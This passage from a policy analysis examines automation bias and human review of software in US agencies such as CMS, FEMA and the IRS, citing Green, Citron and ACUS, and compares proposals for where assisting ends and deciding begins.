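For easy questions this is (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%, and for hard questions it is only about 17%. The 81% is imprecise because the comparison included only four easy questions, but the pattern suggests that advice is riskiest where staff already know the answer. Nava built a real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, and it answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On 89 of the questions, its score fell from 85% to 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

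The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality or change as they worked through the questions. Years of experience made little difference. They took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they spent no extra time checking the advice.

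They also ignored good advice. When every suggestion was right, caseworkers still missed 35% of the hard questions.

The participants help people apply for benefits but do not decide cases. Government eligibility staff have more training on SNAP and might be better at resisting wrong advice. The experiment also left out factors that could make real review worse, such as the time needed to question a chatbot and judge a rambling reply.

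### Does scepticism help?

Scepticism helps only when the software is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, participants who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong and better when it was right. Participants who said they were more familiar also did worse with wrong answers, which suggests that they overrated their knowledge. An agency that simply tells its reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong results but reject more correct ones.

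People may also reject enough good advice to cancel out the errors they catch. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment where participants answered 55% of questions correctly on their own, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After consulting GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, they answered 71% correctly, but they would have scored 75% by copying all of its answers. GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but people might find the remaining ones harder to spot.

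### Experiments that point the other way

In one experiment, however, researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some predictions came from an algorithm and others from a human expert.

A second experiment repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow advice from either an algorithm or a person when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence.

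Selective adherence could make fraud review unfair even if the software treated everyone equally. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1,000 honest people in each of two groups. If reviewers clear 60% of the flags in the first group but only 40% in the second, 400 honest people remain under suspicion in the first and 600 in the second. An error rate for the whole population would not show this difference, and an audit of the model alone would miss it because the reviewers caused it.

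The best evidence that staff can correct software comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and supervisors can overrule it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, according to Green (2022), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. These staff were trained workers handling real cases, unlike the participants in most experiments.

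### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, treats Allegheny as an exception. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, an ability that people have not shown.

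The first part of his argument is empirical. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is right, so they often accept its bad advice and reject its good advice. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk assessments that recommended releasing defendants, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

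Common remedies do not solve the problem, according to Green. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The task is also badly designed, since agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

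If reviewers cannot reliably catch errors, a rule requiring review makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame onto frontline staff. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they had chosen to use the system.

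Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score can never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, its accuracy matters. The same objection applies to OPM's hiring guidance, which asks officials to reach a conclusion that would stand without the software.

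Green does not want agencies to remove human reviewers. He proposes that, before using a tool for high-stakes decisions, an agency justify it in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The agency would test this oversight with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and federal agencies could adapt the notice-and-comment process they already use for regulations. Agencies would then have to keep monitoring the reviewers.

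### How far the argument reaches

OPM's test is less circular for a tool that saves time. A program that finds the relevant page in a 300-page medical file can be useful without changing the decision. A risk score can't be defended this way, because its purpose is to change which cases get attention.

The facial recognition and sentencing examples also involve judgements that are hard to verify on the spot. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year, but a Medicare investigator can call a patient to ask whether the catheters arrived, and an IRS examiner can ask for receipts. Reviews that gather new facts like these should be more reliable than reviews that second-guess a prediction. Michigan's unemployment cases offer limited support for this. The agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator, though these still held up better than the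 fully automated ones.

Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's accuracy on average, so the gains that Gosciak and colleagues measured do not refute him either. He objects to relying on people to catch the algorithm's errors, and the caseworkers mostly failed to catch them.

He also leaves open whether human oversight can be improved, though he doubts that training and better design can fully solve the problem. His critique gives agencies good reason to test their reviewers before citing them as a safeguard, but it does not prove that every form of review will fail.

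### What a real review requires

Reviewers need time to find information the software did not have. If CMS's entire programme integrity staff spent an eight-hour day reading claims, they would have about three seconds for each claim that arrived that day. Reviewers can therefore be thorough only if the models flag few enough cases.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence also matters. Green points to experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The IRS similarly hides the model's risk scores from the employees who review mid-sized companies' returns. These employees presumably know that a model picked the return, so the check isn't fully blind, but they can't defer to its score. Any check is stronger if reviewers also have evidence that the model did not use, such as a report from a field team.

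Reviewers must also know what the tool cannot do. The researchers who withheld the drone model's results for Dekle Beach had built the system themselves, but a county emergency manager who received the same list of addresses might have had no reason to doubt it.

A reviewer's formal authority to overrule the software is not enough if someone else can ignore the reviewer's decision. This happened to the acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities when he objected to some of ChatGPT's reasons for ending grants.

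Overruling the software must also not take a reviewer more effort than agreeing with it. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green suggests studying whether this improves decisions. It could stop careless overrides, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a memo, a tired reviewer has a reason to agree. Asking for written reasons in both cases would remove that imbalance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which having to answer to other people reduced automation bias.

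Performance measures can have the same effect as paperwork. CMS reports suspended payments as an achievement, so a reviewer who clears a provider reduces the total. There is no evidence that this has influenced any reviewer, but an agency could guard against it by also counting the honest providers its staff clear.

Finally, somebody has to check cases the software did not flag, because reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot catch the ones it missed. The IRS did this when it reviewed a sample of large partnerships its model had rated as no-risk. FEMA could do the same with the structures its tool reportedly removed from human review after Hurricane Ian. If the tool had mislabelled 1% of them, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten mistakes, enough to reveal the problem.

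### What overrule rates can and cannot reveal

An agency could measure how often its reviewers overrule the software. Some European guidance treats a very low overrule rate as a sign that a decision is really automated. But the rate alone isn't enough to tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

In the earlier example of a million claims, the reviewer cleared 60% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones, which came to 44% of all flags. Another reviewer could clear the same share by tossing a weighted coin.

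| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule rate | 44% | 44% |
| Fraudulent claims cleared | 400 | about 3,500 |
| Honest claims still on hold | 7,920 | about 11,050 |

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If 97% of a tool's flags are correct, a perfect reviewer would overrule 3% of them, but so might a reviewer who barely reads the files. The Los Angeles caseworkers agreed with their chatbots at about the same rate regardless of the chatbots' quality, so a manager who saw only that rate could not have distinguished a bad chatbot from a perfect one.

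A high override rate can mean that the tool is poor. Green argues that an agency should then improve the algorithm or stop using it, instead of relying on staff to correct it. But staff can also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared official scores and language-model rankings of homeless households with the households that received intensive housing help. All were weak predictors of who got help, partly because the decision depends heavily on whether suitable housing is available at the time. A fraud investigator might likewise drop a correctly flagged clinic because the sum is small or the office is short of staff.

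Agencies could learn more by putting cases with known answers into the ordinary queue. If an agency added 100 flags it knew to be wrong and 100 it knew to be right, the careful reviewer in the example would clear about 60 of the wrong ones and five of the right ones. The random reviewer would clear about 44 of each. Repeating the test for different groups of claimants could reveal selective adherence. The known answers would have to come from thoroughly investigated cases, such as closed audits, and fraud programmes may have few of these.

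### What federal agencies disclose

At a public event in May 2026, Sarah Harvey, a director at GAO, said that a "human in the loop" was crucial to making sure CMS staff consider the full context before stopping payments. Jeneen Iwugo of CMS described the war room's meetings at the same event. FedScoop's account of their remarks does not include how long the team spends on each case or how often it overrules a flag. OMB's inventory form has no question about either figure.

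Some published numbers that appear to show how often reviewers overrule software measure something else. For example, CMS did not suspend payments to most of the laboratories it investigated in its billing campaign, but the software may only have suggested looking at them, so continuing to pay them did not necessarily contradict it.

The IRS's no-change rate comes closer to measuring how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes, because software had selected many of the returns on which examiners found nothing to correct. But it does not show how long examiners spent on each return. The 52% error rate for identity-theft flags in 2024 does not show how many mistakes a reviewer would have caught, because many taxpayers had to clear the flags themselves.

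A useful measure for WISeR, Medicare's trial of approval before treatment, would be how often a clinician approves a request that the software did not. The reported 62% approval rate for first-time requests in Texas combines those approvals with the automated ones. To calculate how often banks overrule its cheque screening, the Treasury would need each bank to report which flagged cheques it paid.

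## Where should the line between assisting and deciding be drawn?

There is no agreed test for when software has taken over a decision. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises the others on procedure, warned in *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that staff could hand too much responsibility to AI. But it left agencies to judge how much is too much, as The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies* (2021) points out. Scholars, officials and campaigners have made six main proposals, which would have different effects in these three cases:

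- After a hurricane, software ranks 10,000 homes by likely damage, and FEMA inspects them in that order.
- A model gives a home health agency a high risk score, and CMS suspends its payments.
- A household applies for disaster aid, and software marks it ineligible because it finds no proof of ownership.

The last case is hypothetical, since FEMA has not disclosed whether software ever refuses a household by itself.

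### A person signs every decision

Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system, according to Green. CMS officials similarly say that a person makes the final decision to suspend payments. The appeal is that a named official is accountable for the outcome and can be asked to reconsider.

Human sign-off failed badly in Colorado in the 2000s, as the law professor Danielle Keats Citron showed in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the results of the state's benefits software. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the software, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that were not in any law. The state took two years to correct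 it.

Citron argues that people trust computers so readily that a system with human sign-off works much like one without it. But Colorado's workers noticed some of the errors and entered false data to get around them, and officials published nearly 6,000 pages of workarounds. Part of the problem was that workers could sign a decision but not easily correct the software.

ACUS wants officials to have the "knowledge and power to be accountable" for decisions that AI influences. It warns that if staff follow a score automatically, the discretion the law gives them may pass to the system's designer. People could then argue in court that the software amounts to a new regulation, which the agency should have opened to public comment. Citron proposes training the officials who hear appeals to recognise automation bias, and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

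Requiring a staff signature would help the household refused aid most, because a caseworker might find a deed that the software had misread. It would add little for the home health agency if CMS staff already sign every suspension. A manager could approve the whole inspection schedule based on the damage map without looking at a single house.

### Software may grant, but only a person may refuse

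Software already grants some benefits without anyone's approval. Citron describes how schools match their pupils' names with records of families on public benefits and automatically enrol the matches for free or cheaper lunches. Refusals can be treated differently. In WISeR, its trial of requiring approval before treatment, CMS requires a clinician to support any refusal. The reasoning for this difference is that a wrong refusal falls on one person, who may not be able to absorb it, while the public shares the cost of a wrong payment.

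Wrong payments still add up, though. Colorado's software also gave food stamps to students who did not work enough hours to qualify, and the federal government sought more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps. An automatic approval can also hurt a family if the agency demands the money back after they have spent it on a new roof.

Software can also shut people out without refusing them. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Staff could not overrule the form because there was no other way to apply. A grandmother caring for a child therefore could not apply, and she received no refusal that anyone could review.

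Some decisions are part approval and part refusal. If a Medicaid provider bills for 12 services and the state normally covers 10, the software may pay for 10 without checking whether the patient's circumstances justify the other two. Supporters of the rule could treat anything short of full approval as a refusal, so that a person would have to consider the other two.

Based on GAO's figures, about 1.7 million applications from the four big disasters of 2024 and 2025 did not lead to aid. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take about 430,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 200 people. That is a lot of staff time, but not an impossible amount, since FEMA had nearly 4,900 inspectors in late 2021, mostly on contract.

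The rule fits the refused household exactly. For the home health agency, it works only if a suspension counts as a refusal, since CMS could otherwise avoid the rule by suspending payments instead of denying them. With the damage map, software could speed up aid to homes it marks as destroyed, but a home at the bottom of the list is neither approved nor refused.

### The line follows the stakes

OMB's high-impact label already depends partly on how serious a decision's effects are. ACUS also considers the risk of staff relying too much on software acceptable in some settings, such as where a system has recently done much better than the alternatives, but not in others.

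Citron looks instead at the type of decision. She would let software handle questions that a rule can settle, such as whether an income is below a limit, but not decisions that require judgement about a person's circumstances. The wording of the law can help to tell them apart, because the word "may" leaves officials room for discretion, as do vague terms that require weighing one value against another. CMS suspends payments over a "credible" allegation of fraud unless it has "good cause" not to, so by her test a person should make that decision.

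Green considers both how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool has passed rigorous, open tests, software can decide mostly or entirely on its own. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, he would have people make most or all of the decision and use software only as far as research shows it helps.

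The stakes of a decision are hard to set in advance because they depend on whom it affects. The same payment suspension may inconvenience a hospital chain but close a small home health agency within weeks, and paying the withheld money later would not reopen it.

Small errors can also add up to a large loss. Suppose finding a fault in benefits software would cost $200,000 in expert time. That expense would be hard to justify if the fault had cost one family $2,000. But if 5,000 families had each lost $2,000, the total would be $10 million. Citron thinks courts applying the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* should count the benefit of correcting the software for everyone it affects.

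Under this approach, software could set the order of inspections if FEMA visited every home soon enough that the wait did little harm. A person should decide on the suspension, at least for a small provider. The household's case is less clear. A rule might be enough to handle a missing document, but a family in an inherited house may have no deed in its own name, and deciding what other evidence to accept takes judgement.

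### Explanation and appeal, whoever decides

Some reformers care less about who makes a decision than about whether people can contest it. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that people should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge adverse decisions based on scores. In *Creating Transparency in Automated Decision Systems for Administrative Agencies*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Wei (2020) warns that people may not even know an automated system played a part in a decision.

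ACUS made similar recommendations for enforcement work, including investigations and audits, in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024). It said that when an agency notifies someone of an action, the agency should state whether software provided "a meaningful basis" for it. This seems broader than OMB's "principal basis", because a score could contribute to a suspension without being one of the main reasons for it. ACUS also wants agencies to publish information about the tools and their data, and to give people a way to complain about a tool. Agencies do not have to follow these recommendations, and less than four months later OMB dropped its own requirement to notify people.

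Explanations can help criminals avoid detection. ACUS accepts this as a reason for secrecy in enforcement, but thinks decisions on individual cases may call for more openness. CMS could tell the home health agency which patients and dates look wrong without revealing how its model calculates the score.

Appeals also take time and may require a lawyer. A federal system that finds parents who owe child support once matched the wrong man to a $206,000 debt. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake, according to Citron.

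She proposes that software keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step and of who entered the data. The official hearing an appeal could then check how the software reached its decision instead of presuming that the decision was right. This would have suited Colorado's software, but a machine learning score may have no readable rules behind it. An audit trail could record the data, the model version and the score, but might not explain the result.

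FEMA already sends households a letter and gives them 60 days to appeal, so the most useful addition would be the name of the document the software could not find. ACUS (2026) is studying the "frontline" stage of such cases, where staff make the first decision on an application before any hearing. The home health agency would gain more from a right to appeal, since it currently cannot appeal the suspension itself. Households at the bottom of the inspection list would have nothing to appeal unless FEMA told applicants how it set the order and let them report damage the map had missed.

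### No use until the agency proves that the tool works

Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the technology became. For other high-stakes uses, he would require the agency to justify the tool before adopting it. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that by automating, agencies give up the expertise and flexibility that justify their power, so they should adopt only tools that strengthen their legitimacy. GAO has applied a similar principle to a method much simpler than AI. It asked for evidence that applicants' ratings of their own damage are accurate before FEMA uses them again.

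The nearest federal equivalent is OMB's April 2026 deadline, by which agencies had to apply the safeguards to high-impact tools or stop using them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* that without such safeguards, agencies cannot check whether some of their riskiest tools work.

The deadline applied only to tools that agencies themselves had labelled high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had moved 32 of them out of the higher-risk category. For more than half of those, the agencies' reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB's wording is "a principal basis", so if agencies applied the narrower version, they may have excluded tools that the policy covers. Still, 85% of the uses with a higher-risk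 label in 2024 kept one in 2025.

The main objection to requiring proof that an AI system works is that agencies often haven't proved that their existing procedures work either. ACUS suggests comparing an AI system with the status quo, since what often matters is whether it does better than the alternatives. Requiring proof only for software could keep a slow and inaccurate process in place for years.

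Agencies can often reduce this problem by testing a tool before it affects anyone. After the next hurricane, FEMA could keep its normal inspection order, run the software alongside, and later check how many badly damaged homes the software would have put last. It could also test the eligibility software on old applications, including some that families had won on appeal. CMS would find such testing harder because it would first have to establish which suspended providers were honest.

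### Fuller automation is fairer and faster

The American Flood Coalition, which campaigns for changes to disaster aid, argues for faster adoption of AI in *AI can make disaster response faster, smarter, and fairer*. It quotes a South Carolina mayor whose community waited four years for FEMA to reimburse it after a flood. Officials there had to give the position of every fallen tree to six decimal places of latitude and longitude, a precision of about 11 centimetres. The coalition considers the manual process unfair because only some communities can pay contractors to handle it.

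Under the proposal, AI would use satellite and drone images to decide which places FEMA visits first, and would organise and initially review survivors' documents, but it would not replace human judgement. The evidence for the proposal is weaker than it looks, because the mayor's complaint concerned aid to local governments, not households, and FEMA could stop asking for such precise coordinates without buying any software.

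Critics of automation make some of the best arguments for it. Citron prefers automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where officials' prejudices are a greater risk than their trust in computers. Green cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants, and warns that too much human involvement could make some decisions worse. A tired caseworker may treat the ninetieth file of the day differently from the first, while software would apply the same rule to both.

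But a mistake in the rule applies to everyone. Citron expected faulty code to hurt some people and help others, whereas prejudiced officials would keep harming the same group. The IRS's largely automated audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims did not fit that expectation, since Black claimants were about three times as likely as others to be audited.

Automation can also influence which policies agencies choose. In Massachusetts, technology specialists dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. ACUS also notes that people may consider a machine's decision inhumane even when it is accurate.

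Damage mapping is the best candidate for fuller automation, because software can rank homes quickly and a wrong rank usually causes only a delay. Payment suspension is the worst candidate, because software that suspended payments immediately would stop a sham company sooner but would stop an honest one just as quickly. Automation could speed up decisions for households, but faster approvals are a much better reason to use it than faster refusals.

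### Where the proposals conflict

| Proposal | Damage map | Payment suspension | Refused household |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person signs every decision | A manager approves the list | CMS staff sign, as officials say they already do | A caseworker signs the refusal |
| Only a person may refuse | Software may speed up aid, but a low rank is not a refusal | A person must approve it | A person must approve it |
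| The line follows the stakes | Software sets the order if every home gets a prompt visit | A person decides, especially for small providers | A person decides unless a simple rule settles the case |
| Explanation and appeal | FEMA explains the order and accepts corrections | CMS describes the suspect billing and hears a challenge | The letter names the missing evidence |
| No use until proven | FEMA first compares the map with inspections | CMS first tracks the providers it clears | FEMA first tests the software on past cases |
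| Fuller automation | Software sets the order | Software stops payment at once | Software decides simple cases |

The sharpest disagreement is over automatic refusals. Suppose the household's insurer has already covered the whole loss. FEMA cannot pay for the same loss again, so under Citron's test, software could refuse the claim using simple arithmetic. If only a person may refuse claims, a caseworker still has to check the file. The check would usually change nothing, but it could reveal that the insurance payment belonged to a neighbour with the same surname.

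The proposals also conflict over timing. If CMS explained its reasons before stopping payment, an honest home health agency could respond, but a sham one would have time to empty its bank account. CMS could instead stop payment first and have someone outside the original team hear the provider's response within days. This would satisfy people who mainly want a fair appeal, but not those who want proof that the model works before CMS uses it.

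Rules about signatures, refusals or appeals do little to protect a home that the map wrongly ranks last, because they apply to decisions and nobody has made a decision about that home. Testing the map before using it, or setting a deadline for visiting every home, would protect such homes better.

### When reviewers leave

A tool meant to assist reviewers may in practice make the decisions when an office is short of staff. Suppose a model raises 400 flags a day and 20 reviewers each spend six hours checking them, which allows 18 minutes per flag. If the office loses 14 reviewers, the remaining six have just over five minutes per flag. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can complete only 144 a day, leaving 256 flags unchecked.

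The office could leave the 256 flags in a queue, which would make honest claimants wait longer, or approve them without reading them, which would leave the decisions to the software. Under OPM's reading of "principal basis", the tool could become high-impact even if its code and the form that reviewers sign stayed the same.

The same happens with inspections. If 100 inspectors each visit five homes a day, they reach all 10,000 homes in 20 days. With 30 inspectors, the last household waits 67 days, so a mistake in the ranking can delay a household's inspection much longer.

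States have cut staff alongside automation before. Florida cut its benefits department's staff by 43% after automating the work, according to Citron, and Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. A 2007 audit then found that the Texas software had made wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. Citron also warned that workers who rely on a system may lose the skills they need to check it.

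Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows similar conditions in federal agencies, but not how much they have changed decisions. Brookings reports that the Trump administration explicitly linked AI deployment to workforce cuts. It found only 160 advertisements for full-time federal jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report, compared with 318 listings mentioning AI skills in 2024 alone. The IRS team that oversees AI had lost over three-quarters of its staff by May 2025. CMS expects suspensions to quadruple.

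None of this is a measured case of a federal tool taking over decisions because reviewers had left. Showing that would require data on how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they overruled the tool, before and after the cuts, and agencies do not normally publish those figures. Software could instead leave staff more time for difficult cases by taking over routine work. The IRS, for example, moved the employees who had classified returns by hand into audit work.

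An agency could limit the risk by flagging only as many cases as its reviewers have time to check. In the example, the office would raise the model's threshold until it produced about 144 flags a day. The model would miss more fraud, but a person could still check every flag.
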